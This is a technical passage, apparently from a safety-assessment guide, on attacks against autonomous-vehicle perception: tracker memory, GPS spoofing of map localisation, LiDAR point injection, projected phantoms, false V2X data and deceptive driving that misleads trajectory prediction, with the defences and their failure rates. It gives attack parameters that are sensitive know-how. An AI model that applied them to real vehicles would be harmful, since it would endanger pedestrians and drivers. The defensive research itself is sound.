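In some newer trackers, a neural network carries a learned summary of each object from frame to frame and updates it with each new image. These trackers have no separate matching step and no explicit $H$ or $R$. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out of Sight, Out of Track* that the network's memory smooths over an error in a single frame but also carries a corrupted summary into later frames. A conventional tracker matches detections again in each frame, which helps limit how far an error spreads.

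These trackers can also hold only a fixed number of objects. One of Bouzidi and colleagues' attacks fills the tracker with false objects until it drops real ones. An appearing attack can therefore cause a missed detection, so an engineer who has assigned the two kinds of attack to different safeguards has to consider them together. On standard pedestrian videos, the researchers' attacks lowered HOTA by up to about 30 points and increased identity mix-ups more than tenfold. The more realistic versions imitated interference with the camera by sound or radio waves, but only in simulation.

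The network's training determines how long an object stays in memory, which makes it difficult to decide how much to rely on tracking. The arithmetic with 6 and 60 frames doesn't apply, so engineers can only measure how the tracker behaves under attack.

### Credit towards each goal

A maker may credit tracking towards the missed-detection goal only for attacks that start after the pedestrian has a track and that suppress detections without moving them. A laser switched on as the car approaches, or a patch that works only at close range, may fit this description. The maker has to show that $R$, as set in the production car, covers the rest of the detection window. A tracker set to $R = 5$ would delete the pedestrian's track after a sixth of a second. The maker must also show that the predicted position stays accurate enough if the pedestrian stops or turns.

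Tracking gets no credit against a coat that works from the first moment the pedestrian is visible, because there are no earlier detections to remember. In that case $H$ makes the missed-detection goal harder to meet, since it discards the few detections the network makes. Tracking also gets no credit against hijacking, at least in a car that tracks objects from camera detections alone. If the LiDAR and radar also update the track, they may correct it, but the maker has to test that with an attack designed to move the box.

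Tracking deserves credit towards the false-braking goal for filtering out random flickers, but very little for stopping attacks. Six frames last only 0.2 seconds, and a life-sized poster is in view for the whole approach. Raising $H$ from 6 to 15 would reduce the chance of a false track from 53% to 21% for the attack that succeeds independently in 90% of frames. It would not help against a poster that fools the network in every frame, and the vehicle would take another 0.3 seconds, or 4 m of travel, to confirm every real pedestrian.

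The long memory that protects real pedestrians also makes false braking harder to limit. A false track can last for 2 seconds after the last false detection. If the example car starts to react at the time of that last detection, with the usual half-second delay and then full braking, it will have slowed from 50 km/h to about 12 km/h by the time the tracker deletes the object. A shorter $R$ would limit this, but would also make real pedestrians easier to erase. Letting a LiDAR with a clear view of the empty spot end the track early could ease this conflict, but an attacker who can remove points from the LiDAR's data could then use the same rule to erase a person.

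## How much to rely on maps and plausibility checks

A *plausibility check* compares a detection with something else the car has measured or stored. For example, the car might end a false track because the LiDAR finds nothing at that spot. Such checks might help with the life-sized poster, against which tracking does not count as a safeguard. The simplest check compares the detection with a stored map.

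### What a map can refute

A high-definition map records things that stay in place, such as lanes, signs and traffic lights. The vehicle can use it to check camera detections, such as a stop sign or lane that isn't on the map. The map has no information about pedestrians, stopped cars or roadworks that began this morning. The lack of a marked crossing isn't evidence that no pedestrian is there, because people also cross elsewhere, as Elaine Herzberg did.

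In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Ben Nassi and colleagues tested a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye driver-assistance unit with projected images, which they call phantoms. The phantoms triggered braking, steering into the oncoming lane and notifications about fake road signs. A check against a map could have exposed the false lane and signs, but not the pedestrian projected onto the road, for whom the Tesla slowed from 18 to 14 mph.

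When a map and a camera disagree, the map may be out of date. Suppose, using invented figures, that the example fleet meets 20 million real stop signs a year, that one in 1,000 of them is newer than the map, and that cars also meet fake signs 200 times a year. The map and camera would disagree about 20,200 times a year, and the sign would be real in 99% of those cases. If the map could cancel the stop, the fleet would run 20,000 real stop signs a year to avoid 200 needless stops. To replace these figures with real ones, a maker would have to measure how quickly its map supplier records new signs.

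The map is more useful for catching missed signs than for ruling out false ones. If it records a stop sign that the camera doesn't detect, the car can stop anyway, which defeats a patch that hides the sign. However, the car will also stop needlessly wherever somebody has removed a sign since the last map update.

### The position behind the map

The car needs to know its own position to use the map. It usually estimates this by combining satellite positioning, inertial sensors and a LiDAR scan that it matches against the map. Many engineers believed this fusion would defeat forged satellite signals because the other sources would outweigh them. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested this belief in *Drift with Devil*, using the fusion software in Baidu's Apollo.

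The software uses a Kalman filter, as trackers do, and a test that excludes outlying readings. In one dimension, the test flags a reading $z$ if

$$\frac{(z-x)^2}{P+R} > 3.841$$

where $x$ is the predicted position, and $P$ and $R$ are the variances of the prediction and the reading. If the combined standard deviation is 10 cm, the filter accepts readings up to about 20 cm from its prediction. If sensor noise has raised it to 50 cm, the filter accepts readings almost a metre away.

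An attacker who sends false satellite readings during these uncertain periods can make the position error grow exponentially. Eventually the false readings dominate the estimate, and the filter rejects the correct LiDAR readings as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

Fusion helped most of the time. Even with the most effective spoofing the researchers could find, 71% of attempts moved the position estimate by less than 50 cm. Driving the car off the road takes a shift of over 90 cm, and putting it in the oncoming lane takes 2.4 m. But an attacker can follow the car and wait until the estimate is uncertain. On six recorded drives, with up to two minutes for each attack, the best settings forced the car off the road at least 97% of the time and into the oncoming lane at least 91.3% of the time. When the attackers had to find the settings beforehand, in at most half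 a day of trials, the rates averaged 84.2% and 80.7%.

During such an attack, the camera correctly detects that the car is leaving its lane, but the map, read at the wrong position, shows the car in the middle of the lane. If the map check can override the camera, the car discards the camera's correct reading.

Some systems use the map to choose which part of the image to search for a traffic light, so an error in the car's position can also make them search the wrong part. *Fooling Perception via Location* (2021) studies attacks that exploit this.

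A map check can't count as independent of the LiDAR channel, because the vehicle also uses LiDAR to find its position on the map. A laser aimed at the LiDAR may hide an object and also make the position less certain, which would make it easier for satellite spoofing to take over the position estimate. Rain and fog also degrade both detection and positioning, and an outdated map makes the LiDAR matching less accurate. If the attack set excludes satellite spoofing from a following car, the maker has to say so before claiming credit for the map.

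Some newer cars use cameras to build a map as they drive. This avoids outdated maps and relies less on satellite positioning, but the map is then subject to the cameras' errors. The false lane in the phantom experiments fooled a camera-based steering system. A mapping network that uses the same images could draw the same lane, and checking the steering system against that map would then make the false lane look real. A maker should treat such a map as part of the camera channel unless tests with false markings show otherwise.

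### LiDAR shadows

Unlike maps, physical checks can apply to pedestrians. A LiDAR can't measure anything directly behind a solid object, so a real object leaves an empty region, or shadow, in the point cloud. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) use these shadows to identify false objects. They found shadows for 98.3% of 607 objects in 120 street scenes, including 41 of 45 pedestrians.

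For an object of height $h$ at distance $d$, and a LiDAR mounted at height $H$, the shadow has length

$$l = d\,\frac{h}{H-h}$$

With the LiDAR 2 m above the road, a child 1.2 m tall and 8 m away leaves a shadow 12 m long. Shadow-Catcher searches the lowest 20 cm of the shadow for laser points. Stray points near the edges are common, so it gives most weight to points close to the object and to the shadow's centre line. It averages the weights, rescales the average to between 0 and 1, and flags the shadow as anomalous if the score is above 0.2.

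Hau and colleagues simulated false cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 m ahead of the car, each in 200 scenes. The check detected 94% of them and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. Many of the wrongly flagged objects had something larger behind them. Hau and colleagues consider these errors less serious because the car still detects the larger object, but if that object is a lorry 15 m behind a pedestrian, a car that brakes only for the lorry may hit the pedestrian.

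The shadow check is reliable only to about 10 m. Farther away, the LiDAR's points are so sparse that an attacker who can inject 200 of them can imitate a real shadow too. The example car has to decide about a pedestrian at 20.7 m, so the check doesn't count as a safeguard at that distance. It could still stop the car from braking for a false object that first appears within about 10 m.

Another check compares each object's position in the LiDAR data with the position predicted from its earlier motion. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports 98% detection success and 91% recall for false cars, but leaves smaller objects such as pedestrians to future work.

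### Motion that fits the label

*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, a system that checks whether an object moves in a way that fits its label. PercepGuard gives a small neural network only the sequence of the object's bounding boxes, and the network predicts a class from their shape, position and movement. If this class differs from the detector's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It needs about five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second.

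On recorded drives, it raised false alarms for 5% of ordinary objects. The attacks were designed to make the detector label a car as a person, which could make the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

| Attacker | Data PercepGuard uses | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the check, uses a patch | Boxes | 99.6% to 100% |
| Adaptive, uses a patch | Boxes | 86% to 99%, depending on patch size |
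| Adaptive, alters over half the image with a projector | Boxes | 42% |
| Adaptive, attacks the camera | Boxes and speeds | 99% |
| Adaptive, attacks the camera and speed sensor | Boxes and speeds | 85% |
| Adaptive, attacks the camera, speed sensor and LiDAR | Boxes and speeds | 73% |

The last three rows come from a simulator, where PercepGuard also used the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. PercepGuard raised false alarms for about 8% of ordinary objects in the simulator. Knowing the car's own speed helps because a "person" who stays directly ahead of a car driving at 40 mph is probably another car.

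PercepGuard also detected 43 of 45 attacks in tests that used a screen mounted on the back of a real vehicle or images projected onto it. In the two attacks it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The adaptive attacks in this test used only small patches.

Other researchers have found the check less effective. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 attacked sequences and measured an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, of 0.781. The published detection rate of 99% and false alarm rate of 5% would give about 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary objects. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an adaptive attack that cut the detection rate to 2.8%, below the false alarm rate. The attack targeted object-following cameras rather than cars, but it shows that 86% isn't a lower limit on detection for adaptive attacks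 in general.

PercepGuard also has little to detect if the label stays correct. When attackers shifted an object's boxes slightly without changing its class, PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes, according to *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024). The poster is similarly hard for PercepGuard to detect because its box has the same shape and motion as that of a person standing still at the roadside.

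In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) check an object's component parts instead. They report that adaptive attacks against this check needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on tracking. But a life-sized photograph of a person might still pass, because it shows all the right parts.

### Projected images

The Tesla that slowed for a projected pedestrian had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have detected nothing there. Nassi and colleagues conclude that such systems rely on the camera when sensors disagree, because ignoring a real pedestrian could be fatal. They also hid a half-second image of a stop sign in a video advertisement on a roadside screen, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road.

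The GhostBusters detector looks for phantoms using only the camera. Four small networks each examine one property of a detected road sign, and a fifth combines the results.

- **Context:** whether a sign belongs in that place, judged from the surroundings with the sign itself masked out.
- **Surface:** whether the sign has an unlikely texture, such as bricks or leaves.
- **Light:** whether it is brighter than a real sign would be.
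- **Depth:** whether parts of the scene shift by different amounts as the car moves, as they do at different distances.

With its threshold set to give no false alarms on the test images, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the phantoms. The test set had 5,108 images, including the phantoms. Even if all of them had shown real signs, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of one in 1,700 signs. The researchers also tried eight attacks that used full knowledge of the networks. The committee of four was over 50% more accurate than its members on average, but all four use the same image, so an attacker can still try to fool them all at once.

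These results are weak evidence about the poster. The researchers trained GhostBusters on road signs at night and on projections onto nine surfaces. A printed poster in daylight doesn't glow, has a smooth surface and can stand on a pavement where people often stand. Depth would help if the picture were on a wall, since the two would shift together. But a life-sized cut-out stands apart from its background just as a person does, and at 22 m a real person looks nearly flat too, because the nearest parts of a body 30 cm deep are magnified only about 1% more than the farthest.

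*PHANTOM* (2025) uses distorted drawings that look like real objects from the right angle. In a simulator, the attack succeeded every time within 7 to 8 m in sunny and cloudy conditions. The example car travels 6.9 m before it starts to brake, so it would have almost reached the drawing by then. The false object could still cause hard braking if the tracker kept it for another second or two.

### Checks that can cancel braking

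A check can add caution, by making the car brake for something the detectors missed, or it can act as a *veto*, by cancelling braking for something they reported. A check that only adds caution can't cause a missed detection, although its false alarms count towards the false-braking limit. A veto reduces false braking but can hide a real pedestrian. If the detectors miss the pedestrian with probability $m$, and the veto rejects a detected pedestrian with probability $v$, the car fails to brake with probability

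$$m + (1-m)\,v$$

Even with perfect detectors, the failure rate is $v$. To meet the limit of one in 1,000, the veto must reject fewer than one real pedestrian in 1,000 under every attack in the attack set. If PercepGuard's 5% false alarm rate is similar for pedestrians and its rejections last through the detection window, that rate is 50 times the limit even without an attack.

An attacker can also trigger the veto deliberately. Suppose a patterned coat makes the camera label a pedestrian as a car. The planner would still receive an object in the vehicle's path and could brake for it. But PercepGuard raises an alarm because the label doesn't match the person's movement. If the vehicle then drops the object, the attacker has hidden a pedestrian the camera had detected, and a more sensitive check makes this attack more reliable. It is safer to keep the object and treat it as a possible person.

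Hau and colleagues designed and tested an attack on their own check. The attacker injects laser points into a real object's shadow to make the object look fake. Because the anomaly score is an average, one point in the most heavily weighted part of an otherwise empty shadow raises the score from 0 to 1. If that score alone could cancel braking, one injected point could keep the vehicle from braking for a pedestrian.

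Shadow-Catcher therefore has a second stage, which uses the number and density of clusters of points to distinguish a false object from a real one with a tampered shadow. An attacker needed at least 200 points to fool it when starting from a shadow with no clusters, and 86% of real shadows have none. Attackers had already demonstrated about that many points, so the margin is thin. The second stage also makes mistakes in ordinary driving. If it wrongly rejected 4% of the 6.9% of real objects that the first stage flags, the car would miss about three real objects in 1,000.

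Shadows are safer when used only to add caution. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* reverses the method by looking for shadows without a detected object and working out where the obstacle must be. An attack that makes the LiDAR network miss a pedestrian leaves the shadow in place, so the planner can brake for the unexplained obstacle. If the check is wrong, the vehicle stops unnecessarily.

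A maker that still wants a veto against projected pedestrians could require the LiDAR to measure the road surface behind the supposed person, not just find no points on them. Removing points would then not be enough to trigger the veto. But in the street scenes Hau and colleagues analysed, a pedestrian 20 to 25 m away had only about 62 laser points on average. An attacker who can control 200 points could in principle move all of the pedestrian's points to the road behind, which would both erase a real person from the LiDAR data and trigger the veto.

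## How much to rely on data from other vehicles

In *cooperative perception*, vehicles and roadside units share sensor data or detections over a radio link, usually called V2X (vehicle-to-everything). The example car could use it to learn about a pedestrian whom its own sensors have missed, or who is still hidden behind a parked van. An oncoming car sees the pedestrian from the opposite side, so the pattern on the coat may not face it, and a laser aimed at the example car's LiDAR doesn't affect the oncoming car's sensors.

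Data from other vehicles helps a lot in ordinary driving. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured an average precision (AP) of 0.56 for a car that used only its own LiDAR, and up to 0.81 when it added data from other vehicles. But if the coat has the pattern on all sides and the oncoming car runs the same network, both cars may miss the pedestrian despite their different viewpoints.

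### What the receiving car can check

Vehicles can share raw data, features or object lists, and the choice determines what the receiving car can verify.

A car that receives raw LiDAR points can check whether they are physically possible. For example, the laser angles must match the sensor, and no beam should pass through a solid object. But attackers can calculate what a real LiDAR would have recorded. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) tested one such published check, CARLO, which detected 78% of their first attack on raw data. When they changed the false points so that no beam appeared to pass through a solid object, CARLO did little better than guessing, and the attack still worked more than 70% of the time.

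Sending features, the patterns that a network extracts partway through detection, takes less bandwidth than sending raw points. The receiving car can check that the feature values lie in the normal range and compare them with other vehicles' features, but the values have no direct physical meaning that it could test.

An object list is the smallest message, and the easiest to compare with the car's own detections. It is also the easiest to fake, because the attacker only has to add an entry.

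### False data with a valid signature

V2X security standards let a receiver check that a message comes from a legitimate participant and wasn't altered on the way. This doesn't stop an attacker who controls a participating car, because the attacker can change the data before the car signs them. Secure hardware could protect the perception software inside each car, but Zhang, Jin and colleagues consider it difficult to deploy and vulnerable to attack. If a poster fooled the perception software in a car that no attacker controls, the hardware would also sign the wrong result.

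Using shared data therefore widens the attack set. The set suggested earlier excluded malicious software inside the vehicle, but once the example car acts on other vehicles' data, its maker also has to consider malicious software inside those vehicles.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls one of three to five connected cars. They ran 300 scenarios for false objects and 300 for hidden ones, with the target always within 30 m of the victim.

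| Data shared | False object appeared | Real object disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Raw LiDAR points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object lists | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The rates for false objects are somewhat generous, because any overlap between a detected box and the intended position counted as a success. The rates for hidden objects matter more for the pedestrian. When cars merge raw data or features, one car that sends false data can erase an object that the victim's own LiDAR has measured, so the victim may fail to brake when it would have braked using only its own data. Pedestrians were easier to erase than vehicles, because few laser points land on them and the detector is less confident about them.

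An attacker who leaves an object off the list it shares achieves almost nothing, because the other cars still report the object. Changing the object's reported position is easier. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) point out in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* that a false box slightly to one side of the correct one can replace it when the receiving car removes duplicates.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also applied the attacks to data that three real cars had recorded on a test site. Apollo stopped for a car that did not exist, and in a merging scenario it reported a collision with a real car that the attack had erased.

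### Comparing maps of free space

To detect such attacks, the same researchers designed Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), in which cars also exchange simple maps of where the road is empty.

1. Each car divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas. Clusters of laser points above the ground are occupied, and the ground between the sensor and the nearest such point is free. Anything hidden behind an object or more than 50 m away is unknown.
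2. The cars broadcast these maps, and each receiver corrects them for the movement of objects since they were made.
3. The receiver merges the maps. If one map shows a place as free and another shows it as occupied, the receiver treats it as unknown, unless its own map covers the place, in which case it trusts its own.
4. The receiver compares the merged map with the objects detected from the shared data. An object in a free area is probably false, and an occupied area without a detected object suggests that somebody has erased one.

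Attackers can fake their own maps to match their false data, but they can't change the maps from honest vehicles. CAD therefore works only if at least one honest vehicle, which may be the receiver itself, can see the place the false data describes. In the simulations, honest maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 m of the victim. If an attacker invents a pedestrian behind a parked van where no honest vehicle can see, CAD has no honest map to compare the report with.

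Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate below 3%. They separately report lower detection rates, 81% to 84%, for the five attacks that usually worked.

The results for pedestrians are much weaker. CAD flagged 38% of missing pedestrians, including those missed through ordinary detection errors as well as attacks, and its false positive rate was about 14%. (The paper prints these two rates in reverse order, as its comparison with vehicles shows.) The main difficulty is size, because CAD raises an alarm only if the maps and detections disagree over a large enough area. Zhang, Zhang and Mao put this threshold at about 2.7 m² in their tests, while a pedestrian covers about 0.25 m². Lowering the threshold enough to detect an erased pedestrian will also make small misalignments between the maps trigger alarms.

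### Small shifts that pass the checks

Zhang, Zhang and Mao exploited this threshold with an attack that shifts the perceived position of a real vehicle by at most half a metre per frame, for three frames. The false position overlaps with the true one, so CAD finds little disagreement. The tracker and the prediction module turn the shifts into an apparent lane change, as with the camouflage that makes a parked vehicle seem to slide sideways.

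In tests on simulated traffic, the attack brought the other vehicle's predicted path to within 3 m of the victim in 19% to 50% of scenarios, depending on the network and on how much the attacker knew. On recordings from real vehicles, the rate was 7% to 11%. With the alarm threshold set to allow 5% false positives, CAD detected 5% to 13% of these attacks, while a random alarm with the same false positive rate would have detected 5%.

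They also ran closed-loop tests, in which the victim's reactions changed what it saw next. In 9 of 12 runs, the victim braked for a vehicle that had stayed in its own lane. It slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h within a second, or about 3.3 m/s², which exceeds the example car's limit of 0.25 g. In 4 of 10 other runs, the attack made a stopped vehicle appear to be out of the victim's path, and the victim braked late. The attacker controlled the only other connected car, so the victim could not check the false data against data from an uncompromised third car, but its own LiDAR was working throughout.

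All the targets were vehicles. A pedestrian is half a metre wide, so a pedestrian shifted by that much would no longer overlap with the true position. That might make the attack easier to notice, but only for a check that reacts to such a small area.

The researchers' own defence, PoseGuard, examines only objects that could affect the car's planned path. If shared data and the car's own sensors give different positions for an object, PoseGuard compares each vehicle's features around that object. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulated traffic and about half of those on real recordings, again with 5% false positives.

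An adaptive attacker could probably evade PoseGuard more often, because it mainly detects unusually large feature values. In single-frame tests, a gentler version of the attack without these values still moved the object close to the intended position in 42% to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of them.

### Turning the defence against an honest car

Several defences go beyond raising an alarm and reduce the influence of a car that disagrees with the others, or ignore its data. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can exploit these defences to silence an honest car without hacking any vehicle or sending any message.

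The TrustFlip attack uses a physical object that LiDAR detectors miss from behind but detect from the side. An uncompromised car behind the object reports no obstacle, while cars to the side report one. The defence treats this disagreement as a sign that the car behind is sending false data. The attacker needs to know the perception network and the defence in advance.

In 430 simulated scenarios with two to five connected cars, the worst result was for MATE, a defence that keeps a running estimate of how far to trust each car. It wrongly distrusted the targeted car in 88% of cases, compared with 13% without the attack. AP fell by up to 6 percentage points across the defences. Because AP averages over all objects, even a small fall can matter if the distrusted car is the only one with a view of the pedestrian. None of the defences excluded a car permanently, but MATE bases its estimate on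 ten frames, which at ten frames a second takes up most of the 1.4-second detection window.

The physical evidence is limited to single sensors. Liu and colleagues built two full-size prototypes and scanned them with a LiDAR on a closed road, with everything stationary. A detector missed both prototypes from behind but found them from the side. The researchers did not test a group of moving cars with a working defence.

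They describe a dilemma between sensitivity and attribution, meaning the ability to tell which car is at fault. A defence that reacts to one disputed object can detect subtle fabrication, but an attacker can cause it to blame an honest car. ROBOSAC, which compares whole scenes, largely resisted TrustFlip because one object hardly changes the scene. For the same reason, it would barely react if a dishonest car erased one pedestrian.

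The two 2026 studies tested the same five defences, and together their results are worse than a simple trade-off. For trust poisoning, the table gives each defence's highest rate in simulated traffic.

| Defence | What it compares | Small shifts detected | Honest car distrusted: with attack | Without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Maps of free space | 5–13% | 51% | Not reported |
| MATE | Tracked objects | At most 5% | 88% | 13% |
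| MADE | Features and detections | 6–8% | 52% | 10% |
| LUCIA | Features | 4–9% | 57% | 37% |
| ROBOSAC | All detections in the scene | At most 5% | Seldom | Not reported |

The detection rates for MATE and ROBOSAC come from single-frame tests with shifts of up to 2 m. Even so, MATE detected almost none of the shifts, yet was the easiest to turn against an honest car. Trust poisoning creates a large disagreement, over whether an entire object exists, while the shifts create a small one. A defence could ignore the poisoning only by tolerating a car that fails to report a whole vehicle, and it could detect the shifts only by becoming more sensitive, which would make it easier to poison.

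Liu and colleagues propose a partial remedy, TrustReflect. Each car applies the defence's test to its own data and marks doubtful areas as uncertain, and the other cars ignore those areas when judging whether to trust it. This lowered MATE's 88% to 29%. But a malicious car could mark an area as uncertain so that withholding what it detects there doesn't reduce the other cars' trust in it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish real uncertainty from false reports of it.

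An assessor should ask about both attacks for newer defences too, such as the trust estimator in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026).

### A defence in which every car may lie

Most of these defences assume the receiving car's own data is trustworthy, which is wrong if someone is spoofing its LiDAR. Yu and colleagues drop this assumption and use the previous frame as the reference. In their tests, the detections in consecutive frames had a similarity of about 0.8 in normal driving and below 0.3 under attack.

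If the similarity falls below 0.35, their method splits the cars, including the receiver, into two groups. It runs detection on each group's data and compares the results with the last good frame. Members of a group that passes gain credit. If $k$ cars are lying, a randomly chosen group contains no liars with a probability of about $2^{-k}$. The method can therefore estimate $k$ from the share $\eta$ of checks passed:

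$$k \approx \log_2 \frac{1}{\eta}$$

For example, if a quarter of the checks pass, about two cars are sending false data, and the method then excludes the two cars with the least credit.

With two of five cars sending false data, one standard attack reduced average precision from 0.81 to 0.17, and the defence restored it to 0.69. Across three kinds of attack, the defence recovered 79% to 87% of the lost precision. It identified every attacker, usually within about four frames, and needed 2.5 extra checks per frame, compared with about seven for two earlier methods.

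Any of the cars may send false data, but the method needs at least one that sends correct data, and a first frame that is entirely correct. Its tests used attacks that disrupt the whole scene. The similarity score is the number of objects that match between two frames, divided by the number of distinct objects across the two frames. If 20 objects are in view and an attacker hides only the pedestrian, the score is 19/20, or 0.95, and the defence does not start. The attacker would have to hide 14 of the 20 to bring the score below 0.35. Yu and colleagues argue that an attack too small to lower the score does little damage, but that isn't true if the missing object is a pedestrian in the car's path.

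### Adding caution, confirming or overruling

The maker can limit the damage from false data by restricting what the car may do with them.

| Use of shared data | What one dishonest car can cause | Honest participants needed to avoid missed detection | Honest participants needed to avoid false braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add caution: respond to objects that only other cars report | False braking | At least one that detects the pedestrian in time | Every car whose reports count |
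| Confirm: count a report only as support for an on-board detection | False braking, if the attacker also fools an on-board sensor | At least one that detects the pedestrian in time | Every car whose reports count while an on-board sensor is under attack |
| Overrule: let shared data cancel or move an on-board detection | A missed pedestrian | Every car whose data count, unless a defence identifies the liars in time | At least one that can see the place is empty |

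If a car uses other vehicles' reports only to add caution, those reports can't hide a pedestrian the car has detected itself, provided it keeps them separate from its own detections. If it merges other vehicles' raw data or features with its own in one network, it in effect lets their data override its own detections, whatever rules the planner follows.

The car can also brake gently in response to an unconfirmed report. Suppose a warning arrives when the pedestrian is 60 m away and the car slows at 2 m/s², which is within the false-braking limit. At 40 m it will be travelling at 38 km/h and can stop in about 13 m instead of 20.7 m. A false warning would delay the car slightly.

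Confirmation from the oncoming car would help with the coat under the two-out-of-three rule, because it could replace the radar's vote. But if an attacker controls that car, its false report could supply the second vote needed to confirm a life-sized poster. The absence of a report must never count against a detection, because the car would then not brake when no other vehicle is nearby to confirm it.

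Letting other cars' reports overrule a detection would be most useful against the poster, since a car that sees it from the side could report that nobody is there. But as with any veto, the car could end up dismissing a real person, and here a stranger could cause that by sending a false report. Outvoting false reports requires true reports from most of the cars that can see the spot.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao mention that a car could discard shared data when its own sensors are good enough. This would prevent other cars from erasing a pedestrian in plain view. But if the coat hides the pedestrian from the car's sensors despite a clear view, the car would also discard the oncoming car's correct report.

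### Credit that depends on who is nearby

Let $f$ be the probability that the car misses the pedestrian without help, and $h$ the probability that an honest connected vehicle reports the pedestrian in time when the on-board safeguards fail. The car then still fails with probability

$$f\,(1-h)$$

For the coat under the two-out-of-three rule, $f$ was about 10%. Reducing the failure rate to 0.1% would require an $h$ of about 99%. If only one car in ten is connected and one oncoming car can see the pedestrian, $h$ is at most 10%, and the failure rate falls only to about 9% at best.

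Even 10% is too high for a requirement that must hold for every attack in the attack set. An attacker can wait until no connected car is near or jam the radio link, either of which makes $h$ zero. A maker therefore cannot count shared data towards the missed-detection goal on an ordinary urban road, however well the data perform on average.

A maker could count a roadside unit that permanently watches a crossing as a safeguard there, if it can show that the unit works under the attack and that the car slows down when it loses contact with the unit. The maker needs separate evidence that the unit is robust, because researchers have designed a patch to hide pedestrians from roadside cameras.

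In 2023, Zhang, Jin and colleagues pointed to road trials in Germany, France, the United States and Japan as signs of progress towards deployment. These trials don't ensure that an honest connected car will be present when the pedestrian crosses. The 2026 attack studies used simulators, recorded drives and open research software, so their rates don't transfer directly to a production system. Until a maker has measured both $h$ and the rate of false reports on its own roads, it can use shared data to make its cars more cautious, but it has to count every needless hard stop that results towards the false-braking limit.

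## Attacks on trajectory prediction and motion planning

Even if the camera, LiDAR and radar detect everything correctly, the car may still brake for nothing or fail to brake for a pedestrian, because its planner also relies on predictions of where road users will be in a few seconds. A prediction network estimates this from each road user's recent positions, sometimes with a map. A typical network uses two seconds of past motion to predict the next six.

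An attacker can mislead this network by driving a real car along a carefully chosen path, without interfering with any sensor. The safeguards discussed so far have no error to correct, because the detector reports the car's position accurately, the tracker follows it correctly, and any other vehicle nearby would confirm its position.

### Deceptive driving

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that alter one car's path in recorded drives by at most 1 m, little enough for it to stay in its lane. The attacks keep the car's speed and acceleration within the normal range in the recordings and search for the path that causes the largest prediction error. Across ten combinations of network and dataset, they increased the average distance between predicted and true positions by 167%. In 62% of attacks, the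 average deviation was more than half a lane width. Attackers who could only query the network did about as well as those who knew its internals.

In one simulated case, a car beside the victim stayed within half a metre of its original path for three seconds. The network predicted a lane change, and the victim planned to brake at up to 12 m/s², almost five times the example car's false-braking limit of 0.25 g. The researchers also reproduced the attack on Apollo in a simulator. But misleading every prediction for three seconds is harder than misleading one. On the dataset used for this comparison, the share of deviations above half a lane width fell from 54% for a single prediction to 22% over three seconds.

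These attacks matter only if a car can drive the paths. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found in *AdvDO* that 9% to 14% of the paths from the earlier attack needed tighter turns than a car can make. The earlier attack took its limits on motion from the recordings, and one dataset contained accelerations above 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can achieve. With realistic limits, the earlier attack hardly increased the prediction error.

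AdvDO searches over acceleration and steering instead of positions, and calculates the path with a simple model of how a car moves. Its attacks still raised the prediction error by more than 50%, and by more than 37% on measures that give extra weight to errors that affect the victim's planning. Cao and colleagues then had two planners drive through 150 recorded scenes using the attacked predictions. A rule-based planner, which always stayed in its lane, collided in 12 scenes. A planner that could swerve collided in 7 but left the road in 23. The other traffic replayed its recorded motion, so some of these collisions might not happen on a real road, where a driver behind could brake.

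Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the earlier attacks could also make the attacker's intended manoeuvre physically impossible. If an attacker who intends to turn left approaches a junction in a way that makes the victim predict otherwise, but can no longer make the turn, the prediction was right. They therefore constrained the attacking car's future motion as well as its past. They tested one prediction network on 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator, each across the path of an oncoming automated car.

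| What the attacker may alter | Average prediction error | Attacker's average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions, with no physical limits | 4.05 m | 53 m/s² |
| Past positions, with limits taken from the dataset | 3.07 m | 49 m/s² |
| Past acceleration and steering | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Past and future acceleration and steering, staying close to the original path | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

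The early methods clearly exaggerated what a driver can do. The third row is a little unfair to Zhang and colleagues, whose method it uses, because the simulator recordings included crashes, and the extreme accelerations in those crashes loosened the limits. The error in the last row is small partly because the network predicted only 1.2 seconds ahead, but it is still about twice the error without an attack.

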